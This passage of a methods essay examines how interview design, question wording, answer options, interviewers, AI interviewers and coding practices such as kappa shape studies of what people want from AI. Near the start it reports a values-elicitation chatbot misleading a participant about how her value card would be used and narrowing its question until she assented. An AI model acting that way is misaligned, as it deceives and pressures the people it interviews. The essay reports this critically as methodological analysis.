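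She accepted this for Christians but objected to encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in what she considered a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with all users. That was misleading, because the graph is meant to combine everyone's cards into one target for training a model. She said no again. When the chatbot asked whether the card was right for her own conversations, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no revised card.

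One participant wanted the chatbot to say "don't do it", but her value ended up in a branch of the graph that leaves the decision to the user's conscience. Under the branch's winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience.

Klingefjord and colleagues consider the loss of ideology a success, because they think slogans often come from social pressure and hide what a person cares about. They also found that people whose first messages seemed more ideological felt just as well represented as the rest. Someone who regards opposition to abortion as a carefully considered moral conviction would say that the interview removed what the participant wanted to express. This disagreement is about what a value is, so more approval ratings cannot settle it. But researchers could show participants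 both the card and a plain rule based on their first message, and ask which should guide the chatbot.

Some of the approval may reflect how general the cards are. In one test, participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers took this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But if participants find a card about a child's homework just as suitable for advice on abortion, the cards may also appeal too broadly to show which values suit which situation. The system had also chosen cards similar to each participant's own, which would have reduced any difference between the two percentages.

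The judgements of wisdom depend even more on the model. GPT-4 first described what two values were "really about", then what the person had clarified by moving from one to the other, and the researchers designed the stories to suggest a gain in wisdom. In their example, a parent moves from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity after realising that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully. A writer with different views on parenting could have told an equally plausible story about a parent who learned that curiosity achieves nothing without discipline.

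Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and call for more research on how much. A direct test would randomly give half the participants the original story and the other half a reversed one. If a majority in each group said that the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling rather than participants' beliefs about the two values.

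### A rival account of values

Other researchers would design the interview differently because they disagree about what values are. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social positions affect what they know. They argue that values take shape in particular situations, and that nobody can fix a value's exact meaning beforehand. People may interpret the same value differently, act on it in different ways, or rank it differently against other values. For example, two people who both want a fair loan system may disagree about whether fairness means treating similar applicants alike or doing the most for the worst-off.

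Both accounts reject one-word values and hold that context matters. But Klingefjord and colleagues want cards that carry over to new contexts, while a researcher who followed Arzberger and colleagues would record each judgement with the situation that produced it and expect to ask again when the situation changed. A researcher who followed Klingefjord and colleagues might see a participant's change of mind as moral learning, with one value wiser than the other, where one who followed Arzberger and colleagues could see two values that fit two situations, with no ranking between them.

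A designer who defines values as criteria for choosing should also check that an interview captures how people choose. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports that interviews elicit "traits, not decision policies". An AI interviewer asked participants one open question about each of ten psychological domains, then three to five more based on their answers. Participants also responded to a set of dilemmas. The interview sought personal stories rather than criteria for choosing, so the result may not apply to values cards. But Klingefjord and colleagues could run a similar check by testing whether people's cards predict which chatbot replies they prefer.

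### Preferences that people construct while answering

A method can also affect answers because people may have no settled view until someone asks. In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1991) described two opposite assumptions researchers might make. One is that people already have articulated values on most subjects, so the researcher only has to ask clearly, and an answer that changes with the wording is a mistake. The other is that people have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for anything unfamiliar. On this view, a brief neutral question gives people too little help, and their answer depends on whatever comes to mind.

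Some of the best-known evidence for the second view comes from gambling experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971). They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. No fixed ranking of the bets can explain both answers. One explanation is that naming a price makes people concentrate on the size of the prize. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences as they respond, so the method of asking helps produce the preference.

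Wording matters for familiar political questions too. In 1940, the American pollster Donald Rugg asked some people whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy and others whether it should "allow" them. Among those with an opinion, 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75% of the second would not allow them. Asking whether companies should "forbid" or "allow" a chatbot to give medical advice could produce a similar gap, and either version would look reasonable in a published questionnaire.

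If participants had no definite opinion before the interview and constructed one during it, there was no true figure for the researcher to misstate, so it would be wrong to call one of Rugg's two percentages the public's real opinion and the other a distortion. A result is still flawed, though, if it depends on who wrote the question. This would happen if a designer who favours strict limits on AI would naturally write "not allow" and one who opposes them would write "forbid".

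Researchers should also be able to tell which answers people formed on the spot, which they can do by asking the same people again a few weeks later in different words. If the answer stays the same, the person probably already held that opinion, or has at least settled on it since. If it changes, the researcher can show the participant both answers and ask which she would stand by. Her reply is no freer of the researcher's influence than the first two answers, but she gives it knowing how the wording affected her.

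### Leaving out an answer

The choice of answer options can have an even larger effect than the wording. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website decided whether a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex and social status. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They also showed weaker preferences for sparing women and people of higher status.

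In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the two-option format had produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. Participants who must choose whether an old person or a young person dies have no way to say that age should not matter. In their new studies, participants could also choose to have the car decide without considering the feature being tested. An overwhelming majority wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status.

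The larger experiment could not have discovered this by recruiting more people. Its forty million decisions show very precisely which way people lean when they have to pick, but not how many would refuse to pick on that basis. The new option does not reveal people's true preference either. Some participants may have chosen "Treat everyone equally" because it sounds admirable or spared them a hard decision. The formats also differ somewhat in what they measure, since participants respond to concrete emergencies in one and choose a general policy in the other. An engineer might need both answers, but a company that published only the forced-choice answer would be telling regulators that the public wants cars to discriminate by age.

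The studies of chatbots have similar gaps. OpenAI's participants ranked four ready-made replies and could not ask for a fifth. To find missing answers, a designer can ask open questions first, then make every common reply an option in the final survey. Adding the options "none of these" and "this should not matter" also shows how many people reject the choice itself.

### Interviewers, briefings and facilitators

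An interviewer's views can affect answers even when the questions stay the same. In 1914, a team interviewed about 2,000 destitute men in New York about the causes of their poverty. *Contagious Bias in the Interview* (Rice, 1929) compared the records of two of the interviewers. One, who supported prohibition, blamed drink much more often, while the other, a socialist, more often blamed industrial conditions. The men's own explanations, as the interviewers wrote them down, differed in the same direction.

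Rice thought the interviewers had passed their opinions on to the men. The interviewers might also have written down the men's answers selectively. A second person can now check the notes against a recording to separate the two explanations. Detecting whether interviewers influenced the participants still requires several interviewers, with participants randomly assigned to them.

Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, worked out in the 1960s how much such differences reduce a study's precision. If each interviewer conducts m interviews, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

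1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that is due to differences between interviewers. Suppose ρ is only 0.02. If each interviewer talks to 51 people, the factor is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2, so a study of 1,000 people is only as precise as a study of 500 would be without interviewer effects. But ρ gives no warning of a bias that all the interviewers share.

In organised deliberations, whoever writes the briefing and chooses the witnesses may influence participants at least as much as whoever leads the discussion. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information, visiting the site and hearing witnesses than during their formal discussion. This was one small jury, so the evidence is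 only suggestive.

Reviewers who check a briefing for balance can catch claims they recognise as contentious, but they are less likely to notice a framing they all take for granted, such as that the main question about AI agents is how much to restrict them. The choice of experts can also narrow the discussion unnoticed. A panel of two computer scientists who disagree about safety looks balanced, yet neither may raise the concerns of workers or religious groups. An organiser with enough participants could ask people with opposed views to choose separate expert panels, then randomly assign groups of participants to hear one panel or the other. The difference in the groups' final opinions would measure the effect of the choice of experts.

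Facilitators decide who speaks, for how long and in what order. In the simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later. If people behave the same way, a facilitator who always invites the most confident person to sum up affects the result without expressing an opinion. Organisers can randomise the speaking order and rotate facilitators between groups, then check whether the results depend on who facilitated.

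### AI models as interviewers and summarisers

An AI interviewer doesn't get tired, and researchers can give it the same instructions for every participant. This removes the differences between interviewers that Kish's formula measures. But any tendency in the model biases the whole study, and conducting more interviews doesn't reduce that bias.

Before its survey of Claude users, Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. The researchers put the study's goals and their hypotheses about each group into the interviewer's instructions. The model used these to write questions and plan the conversation, and researchers edited the plan. The model then conducted interviews of 10 to 15 minutes and helped to analyse them.

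The researchers wrote their prior views into the interview instrument, which makes those views unusually easy to see. A human interviewer who has read the project proposal also knows the hypotheses, but researchers could easily run an AI interviewer without them, or with opposite ones, and compare the transcripts. Anthropic reported no such comparison. It acknowledged that participants may have changed their answers because an AI was asking about AI, and that different researchers might reach different conclusions. It also released the transcripts, so outsiders can look for leading follow-up questions, although they cannot find out how participants would have answered different ones.

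About 97% of participants rated the conversation at least five out of seven for capturing their thoughts, but a follow-up question that nudged people towards a flattering account of themselves could receive the same ratings. Anthropic's comparison of the interviews with records of how people use Claude is more informative. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's role in their work mainly as helping them do a task, and 35% as doing the task for them. In the usage records, 47% of tasks fell into the first category and 49% into the second. People may describe themselves as more involved than they are, but the interviews counted people while the records counted tasks, and the samples differed. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap, if any, came from the interviewer.

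In the study of 80,508 Claude users, the interviewer always asked about hopes before concerns. Anthropic found that people who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to fear the corresponding harm. Those who valued emotional support, for example, were three times as likely to fear dependence. Anthropic recognised that the order of the questions might have caused this, but argued that it could not explain everything, because an effect of the interview's structure should be about the same size for all five pairs of benefits and harms. Instead, people who valued the benefit were between 1.6 and 3.0 times as likely to fear the harm, depending on the pair.

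That argument rules out only a uniform effect. To learn about concerns, the interviewer asked people to name developments "contrary to your vision or what you value". Someone who has just described AI as a comforting companion will naturally think of dependence, while someone who wants help starting a business could mention competition, unreliable software or taxes. The wording could tie some hopes to their matching fears more strongly than others. People may still really feel both the hope and the matching fear, as many quotations from the interviews suggest. Asking a random half of the participants about concerns first, without mentioning their vision, would have shown how much the order and wording mattered.

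*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) criticizes the field for judging AI interviewers mostly by the amount and quality of the text they obtain. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), for example, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 students to chat with either an AI model or a trained but inexperienced human interviewer. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text in a similar time. The researchers also assessed how specific and relevant the answers were. A biased interviewer could do well on all these measures, and asking more questions gives it more opportunities to steer the answers. With only 41 people, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest shift in opinions.

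Some newer systems choose their questions by calculation, which makes the designer's priorities easier to see. The interviewer built by Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, aims to maximise

U = αC − βL + γE

where C is how well the interview covers the researchers' list of topics, E is how well it covers relevant topics that the participant raises, and L is the burden of answering. Researchers set the weights α, β and γ. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation might continue, including the participant's replies, and favours the one with the highest expected score. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, participants rated its interviews as better and more adaptive than those of an earlier kind of system.

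Researchers' prior views can enter through the list of topics and the weights, and a model's expectations can enter through the simulated replies. The formula also has no term for whether a question is neutral. Suppose the list includes worries about losing skills. A neutral question such as "How has your work changed?" might be expected to add 0.4 to coverage, while "Do you worry that your skills are fading?" might add 0.7. If both questions are equally burdensome, the leading question scores higher. Anugraha and colleagues note that researchers can add other terms, which could include a penalty for questions that suggest an answer.

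AI models can also write the statement that a group adopts. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings and showed the members the winning statement. The members criticised it, and the first model drafted revisions.

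In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The researchers also compared the statements numerically with what participants had written, which is a better check on slant than approval alone. They found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. However, group members' views often converged after they read the statements, and neither the ratings nor the text comparison shows whether a different model would have led the same groups to a different agreement. Researchers could test this by giving the same opinions to models from several companies, or to one model with opposing instructions, and comparing the positions the groups reach.

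### Varying the instrument on purpose

Pollsters have long used the method behind Rugg's experiment. They write two or more versions of a question, randomly assign participants to one of them, and report the difference. Because the groups are similar, any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the wording. If n people answer each version and opinion is close to evenly split, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

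1.96 × √(0.5/n)

With 500 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 21-point gap that Rugg found but not a 3-point gap. With 40,000 per version, which Anthropic's interviews could have provided, it is about 0.7 points. Large AI-led studies can therefore test for small effects of wording and order at almost no extra cost. Researchers should fix the versions beforehand and publish all the results, so that they can't just choose the wording that gave the answer they liked.

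Two versions by the same author may share that author's assumptions, so a stronger comparison uses two instruments built on rival theories of value. A random half of the participants could complete a values-card interview, and the other half could judge specific situations as Arzberger and colleagues recommend. The team running each instrument would turn its results into rules for a chatbot. The researchers would then apply both sets of rules to the same new prompts and count how often the two sets called for different replies. The choice of theory matters mainly where the replies differ, and in those cases the developer has to decide which theory to follow and should say so. Both instruments could still share a bias, for instance if the same AI model conducted all the interviews.

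People with opposed views can also review the questions before anyone answers them. Each reviewer should work alone and mark which way each question seems to lean and which answers are missing. The designer can rewrite a question that reviewers on both sides consider slanted. If the reviewers still disagree, each side can write its own version, and researchers can randomly assign participants to the versions to measure how much the wording changes their answers.

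A company studying its own product has particular reason to have critics help write the questions. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. That result is convenient for a company that sells access to Claude. Research on earlier technologies points the same way, so there is no need to suspect it, but questions written partly by critics of heavy AI use would have made it more persuasive. Anthropic has tried something similar with usage data, noting that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions. For *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, while Anthropic ran the data collection.

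Designers can write a short list of neutral follow-up questions, such as "Can you say more about that?" and "What do you mean by fair?" When an answer does not fit the options, the interviewer can repeat the options without suggesting one. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, gives the example of a respondent who answers "Liberal" when the choices are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal". The review calls research on the quality of more inventive follow-up questions inconclusive.

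Instructing a model to be neutral does not guarantee that it will be. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) wrote neutrality requirements and a probing strategy into the model's prompt, then had research assistants impersonate unusual respondents and record the model's behaviour against a checklist of possible faults. Such tests can find obvious leading questions but are less likely to catch a probe that the whole research team considers harmless. For example, asking what someone hopes productivity will bring them assumes that they want it for the sake of something else. A more even-handed question would ask whether they value it for itself, for something else, or both. However, an interviewer limited to scripted probes could miss an unexpected answer worth pursuing.

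### Measuring the wish to please

Participants may also guess what the researchers want and try to provide it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) proposed creating this pressure deliberately. Researchers tell some participants, chosen at random, that they expect high answers, and tell others that they expect low ones. If people shift their answers toward the hint, and the hints are at least as strong as any the study gives by accident, the answer people would have given without pressure lies between the two groups' results.

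Suppose a company asks people whether its chatbot should refuse to give personal medical advice. Among those told that the researchers expect them to say yes, 63% say yes, compared with 56% among those told that the researchers expect them to say no. The share who would say yes if no one were trying to please the researchers should then be between 56% and 63%. If the company's ordinary survey found 60%, the wish to please could not have changed that result by more than four points.

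Across 11 standard tasks from experimental economics, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, that would be about 6.5 percentage points. Effects might be larger in interviews about AI, because the interviewer is itself an AI. Researchers could check this by adding the two hints to a small random part of an AI-led study. The method covers only participants' wish to please, so a survey could pass this test and still have a missing answer option or a misleading briefing.

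### Returning interpretations to participants

Researchers can also show participants a summary, label or proposed rule and ask them to correct it. This is the most direct check for misstatement, but David Thomas (2017) reviewed the wider practice in *Feedback from research participants* and found little evidence that it improved research findings. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, found that sending interviewees their transcripts added little to accuracy and risked having them remove valuable material.

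The lack of changes may mean that the researchers' interpretations were usually right, or that participants found it easier to approve a reasonable summary than to explain what was wrong with it, especially when an expert had written it. The values-card interviews suggest that both happen. When the system replaced a participant's card with a similar existing one, 95% felt that the new card represented them well, and many of the matches were probably good. But the participant who objected to "Religious Adherence" had to refuse twice, and the chatbot responded by narrowing the question until she could say yes.

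The check would be more demanding if participants had to choose between interpretations. A researcher could write two accounts of what a participant said, or ask a colleague with opposing views to write the second, then present them in random order and let the participant reject both. For the abortion interview, one account might be that the participant thinks ChatGPT should respect each user's faith, and the other that they think it should discourage abortion. Participants should also see the final rule that will guide the model and some replies the model would produce, because a person can fully agree with a summary and still object to how a developer uses it.

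## Coding what people said, and what coder agreement proves

After the interviews, someone has to sort the answers into categories. A second person can easily repeat this work, and many researchers report how often two coders gave the same passage the same label. Two coders can agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake, though readers tend to take a high rate of agreement as a sign that the result doesn't depend on who did the coding.

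### From transcripts to categories

Suppose researchers ask people what an AI agent should do when its user is about to take a serious risk. They want to count how many answers favour autonomy (the agent should respect the user's decision) and how many favour protection (the agent should step in).

The researchers first have to divide the transcripts into units to code. Survey answers come in separate boxes, but people in interviews digress and return to earlier points. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data*, a paper based on HIV research, notes that "respondents do not speak in text units." If a participant says, "I'd want it to warn me, but in the end it's my money," a coder who treats this as one unit has to pick a single label for a mixed opinion, while a coder who splits it at the comma can label each side separately.

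*Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes a project based on 101 interviews with people at think tanks and government research units. Two coders could choose the same category for overlapping text but start or stop in different places, because one had included the background to a remark. The researchers therefore had both coders label the same sections. This makes the comparison fair, but both coders then depend on the same decision about where each passage begins and ends.

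Next, someone drafts the codebook. The lead researcher on Campbell's project began with several dozen codes and explained them to an undergraduate assistant. The two then coded the same transcript separately, compared their labels and discussed the differences. They dropped or merged codes that had caused trouble, tightened the definitions, and tried again on a new transcript. Dozens of codes were hard to keep in mind, so they eventually went through each transcript twice, using half the codes each time. They were satisfied after 11 transcripts, by which time they had 60 codes. At that point, a single knowledgeable coder can label the remaining transcripts.

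These revisions can change what a study finds. The easiest way to raise agreement is to remove the categories that coders find difficult, but Campbell and colleagues warn against simplifying a codebook until it misses important meanings. In a study of values, a wish for privacy is usually easy to spot, but a wish to be treated with respect may be implied by a whole anecdote. A team that keeps only the codes its members readily agree on will report more values like privacy and fewer like respect. Merging codes has a similar effect. If Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had split up their broad "truthfulness" category, their coders would probably have disagreed more often, but readers would have learned more.

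### Cohen's kappa and 100 passages

Two people who label passages at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the most commonly reported measure of inter-coder reliability, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. If both coders label half the passages "autonomy" and half "protection", they will both choose "autonomy" by chance 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both choose "protection" another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%.

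Suppose that, of 100 passages, 40 clearly favour autonomy, 40 clearly favour protection and 20 are ambiguous. Suppose also that the speakers in the ambiguous passages are evenly split between the two views, so the true share for autonomy is 50%.

Two coders with no leaning either way might guess independently on each ambiguous passage. On average, they will agree on 10 of these 20 passages, and so on 90 of the 100 overall. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the coders correctly estimate the autonomy share at 50%.

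Two other coders might both think that AI companies are too protective of their users, and read every ambiguous passage as a call for autonomy. Because they share this bias, they would agree on all 100 passages. Kappa would rise to 1, and the estimate would rise to 60%.

A third pair might hold opposite views, with one coder reading all 20 ambiguous passages as autonomy and the other reading them all as protection.

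| How the coders read the 20 ambiguous passages | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Estimated autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each guesses independently | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Both choose autonomy | 100% | 52% | 1.00 | 60% |
| One chooses autonomy, the other protection | 80% | 48% | 0.62 | 60% and 40% |

A team that required a kappa of at least 0.8 would accept the biased pair and send the opposed pair back for more training. But the opposed pair's two estimates average 50%, and the gap between them shows how much depends on the ambiguous passages. Retraining could easily make matters worse. If the team added a rule that any mention of "my decision" counts as autonomy, the opposed coders might agree perfectly, and the estimate would move to 60% because the team had written one coder's reading into the codebook.

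Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers prefer Krippendorff's alpha when they have more than two coders, when some coders have labelled only some of the passages, or when the labels form a scale. If coders rate answers from 1 ("never intervene") to 5 ("always intervene"), alpha can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha also pools all the coders' labels to calculate the agreement expected by chance, whereas kappa uses how often each coder chose each label. For the opposed pair, alpha is 0.60, slightly below the kappa of 0.62. Kappa is slightly higher because the two coders disagree about how common each opinion is, which a reader worried about slant would want to know.

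Both measures are hard to interpret for rare categories. Suppose two coders each apply the label "religious duty" to five passages out of 100, with only two passages in common. They agree on 94 passages, including 92 that neither of them labelled, but kappa is only 0.37. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* (Halpin, 2024) lists low scores despite high agreement as one of kappa's disadvantages. In this case the low score is justified, because the coders agreed on only two of the eight passages that at least one of them labelled "religious duty".

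There is no agreed minimum score for coder agreement. Halpin cites some guidelines that recommend 0.8 or 0.9 and another that classes anything above 0.6 as "substantial". Halpin also objects to measuring agreement only among the people who developed a codebook, because this "risks creating the illusion of rigor". Those people have spent weeks learning to read passages the same way. If newcomers get the same labels using the written definitions, the codebook does not depend on the team's unwritten understandings, though it may still contain the team's assumptions.

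### Whether discussion corrects errors or produces conformity

Many teams have their coders discuss their disagreements and then report the agreed labels. Lakens (2026), in *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, summarizes Campbell's results, in which agreement between two coders averaged 54% before discussion and 96% after they had resolved 91% of their disagreements.

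Discussion probably corrected many errors. The interviews concerned economic policy advice, which the lead researcher knew far better than his assistant, so he would have recognised references that the assistant missed. Campbell and colleagues also wanted the codes mainly as an index, so the lead researcher could later find every passage on a theme. A disagreement about one label matters less for that purpose than in a study that reports what percentage of people hold each value.

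But an undergraduate has other reasons to give way when he disagrees with the professor who hired him. Expertise in economic policy helps a coder understand what an interviewee is referring to, but seniority at an AI company doesn't make anyone a better judge of whether an ambiguous remark favours autonomy or protection.

*Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research* (Halpin, 2025) describes how deference and bargaining shaped coders' agreement on two of Halpin's own projects. In a study of educational materials for cancer patients, a senior researcher and a medical illustrator coded the interviews together. The illustrator often deferred to the researcher, and the final codes tended to follow the researcher's interpretations, although nobody had intended this. On a project about recruiting pregnant women for health research, coders from different disciplines would give up a label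 on one passage in return for support on another, and the team rarely wrote these bargains down. Halpin connects such cases to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people went along with a majority that was plainly wrong.

These are recollections from a few projects, so they show that conformity can occur in coding teams, but not how common it is. A team that has kept its original labels can check for it. Suppose two coders discussed their disagreements and resolved 42 of them. If both were equally careful and the disagreements came from slips, each should have changed her mind about 21 times. If the junior coder gave way 38 times, she either made far more mistakes or deferred. To find out which, the team could show an outsider the 42 passages with both original labels, without saying who chose each label or which one prevailed. If the outsider picked the winning label only about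 half the time, the discussion made the coding more uniform but probably no more accurate.

### The dispute over whether to seek agreement

Some researchers think all qualitative work should be tested this way, and others think the test makes no sense for much of it. The dispute matters here because companies and academics use both styles of analysis to study what people want from AI.

O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, argue that measuring agreement between coders makes an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. They also argue that when separate people reach the same interpretation, its meaning "extends beyond an individual researcher". Kathleen MacQueen and colleagues, who developed codebooks at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, treated disagreement as a sign that a code was ambiguous. In their 1998 guide, they expected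 agreement to come from having several people code the same text, comparing the results and rewriting the definitions, rather than from coders naturally seeing the same themes.

Lakens, a psychologist who works on research methods, argues that a researcher who rejects reliability can easily tell whatever story she likes. He complains of "extremely biased qualitative studies" of science, whose authors, he says, clearly wanted a particular result. He now plans to make independent coding standard practice in his group and to pay critics to check the coding of themes.

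*One size fits all?*, by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, begins with a reviewer who told them to explain how they "attempted to avoid bias", a request they think misunderstands their work. They distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in text. In "coding reliability" approaches, several people apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. "Codebook" approaches also use a structured list of codes but usually don't treat agreement as a measure of quality. The "reflexive" approach, which Braun and Clarke developed, has no codebook, and one analyst may do all the work, developing themes through long engagement with the data. On this view, interpretation is the analyst's contribution, so there is no reason to expect someone else to produce the same themes, just as we wouldn't expect two historians to write the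 same book.

One of their examples, a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong by Ho and colleagues, shows what this approach can offer. To consider what his participants had left unsaid, the researcher drew on his experience of hiring domestic workers and of having been a junior nurse, and looked for similar and contrasting language elsewhere in the data. A second coder with no experience of either side of such a relationship might have missed what he noticed, and her disagreement would not have shown that he was wrong.

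In the same example, a reader might worry that a researcher who employs domestic workers would hear their complaints as an employer. Because he described his position, readers know to ask about this, but they can't tell from the description whether it happened. The more recent *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research* (Braun and Clarke, 2024) asks for "reflexive openness" about the researcher and for a good fit between a study's theory, questions and methods. Both make a report easier to evaluate, but neither requires anyone with a different outlook to look at the transcripts.

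A reliability check provides evidence that the labels don't depend on one coder's quirks, provided that the coders worked separately. It does little to protect against a slanted codebook or an assumption that both coders share. A reflexive report lets readers see who interpreted the data and dispute the argument, but they can't tell from it how far another interpreter's conclusions would have differed.

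I think the standard should depend on the claim in the report, so neither side of the dispute is right for every study. When a company announces that 60% of participants favour autonomy, it implies that other people coding the same responses would get roughly the same number, so it should show that they do.

A thoughtful reflexive analysis may be the best way to find ideas for others to test, such as the idea that people who say "safe" are often talking about dignity. A developer misuses such an analysis by presenting its themes as a measurement of public opinion. Braun and Clarke also object to mixing the two kinds of work in this way, since they want researchers to judge each by its own standards.

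### AI models as coders

Large interview studies now depend on AI models for coding, because nobody could label tens of thousands of transcripts by hand. Researchers usually evaluate the models by measuring their agreement with people, which is often high when people have written the codebook. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jennings and colleagues in which GPT-4o, now an old model, applied a human codebook to transcripts about medical education. It agreed with the human coders 96% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.71. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to create its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones. They judged another 26% reasonable alternatives and 42% unreasonable.

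The models in that study sometimes overinterpreted a speaker's tone, lost track of meaning from one segment to the next, or confused hypothetical events with real ones. The last mistake could matter a great deal in a study of values, because people often explain what they want by imagining what might go wrong.

Agreement with people is a good test only if the people are right. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, using 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five AI models coded the messages with a codebook of 72 codes. To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of codes both had given a message by the number at least one had given it. The people scored 0.52 with one another but only 0.30 with the models, so by the usual standard the models had done worse.

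The researchers then showed an education expert 855 pairs of label sets without saying who had produced them. When the expert had a preference between a person's labels and a model's, they chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference well within chance. For some codes, the human coders had agreed with one another on a reading that the expert rejected. When only one side had applied the code for skills in English language arts, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses but 30% of the people's. The people had apparently all been too reluctant to use it. The result was reversed for "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to students' different levels), with 86% for people and 27% for models.

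This is unusually direct evidence that trained coders can share a bias that their agreement hides. But it rests on one expert's judgement of typically fewer than 20 disputed cases per code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the human coders. In a study of values, where the coders' disagreements may be political, people with opposing views, or the participants themselves, would need to judge the disputed cases.

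The choice of model mattered more than whether a person or a model did the coding. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's labels to the human coders' in 59% of decided comparisons, but preferred those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, in only 37%. GPT-4o left 41% of messages unlabeled, while the human coders left 2%.

Such differences can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For some models, the error rate was about 5% on detecting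 humour but over 65% on classifying ideology, a task closer to those in a study of values.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could have produced a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, just by choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings of the prompt. Yet prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain. No style is reliably safer than the others, but a researcher can still exploit the differences between them by trying several and keeping the most convenient result. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

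Baumann and colleagues also found no relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how risky it was to give that task to a model. A high human kappa is therefore no reason to skip checking the model. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, since stronger models had lower risk in the study. But the study treated human labels as correct, so some of the model errors it counted may have been human errors of the kind Liu and colleagues found.

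Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), two models that were both wrong agreed 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

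Kish's formula for interviewers shows how little an extra model can add. If the errors of n coders have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their results reduces error only as much as this number of independent coders would:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

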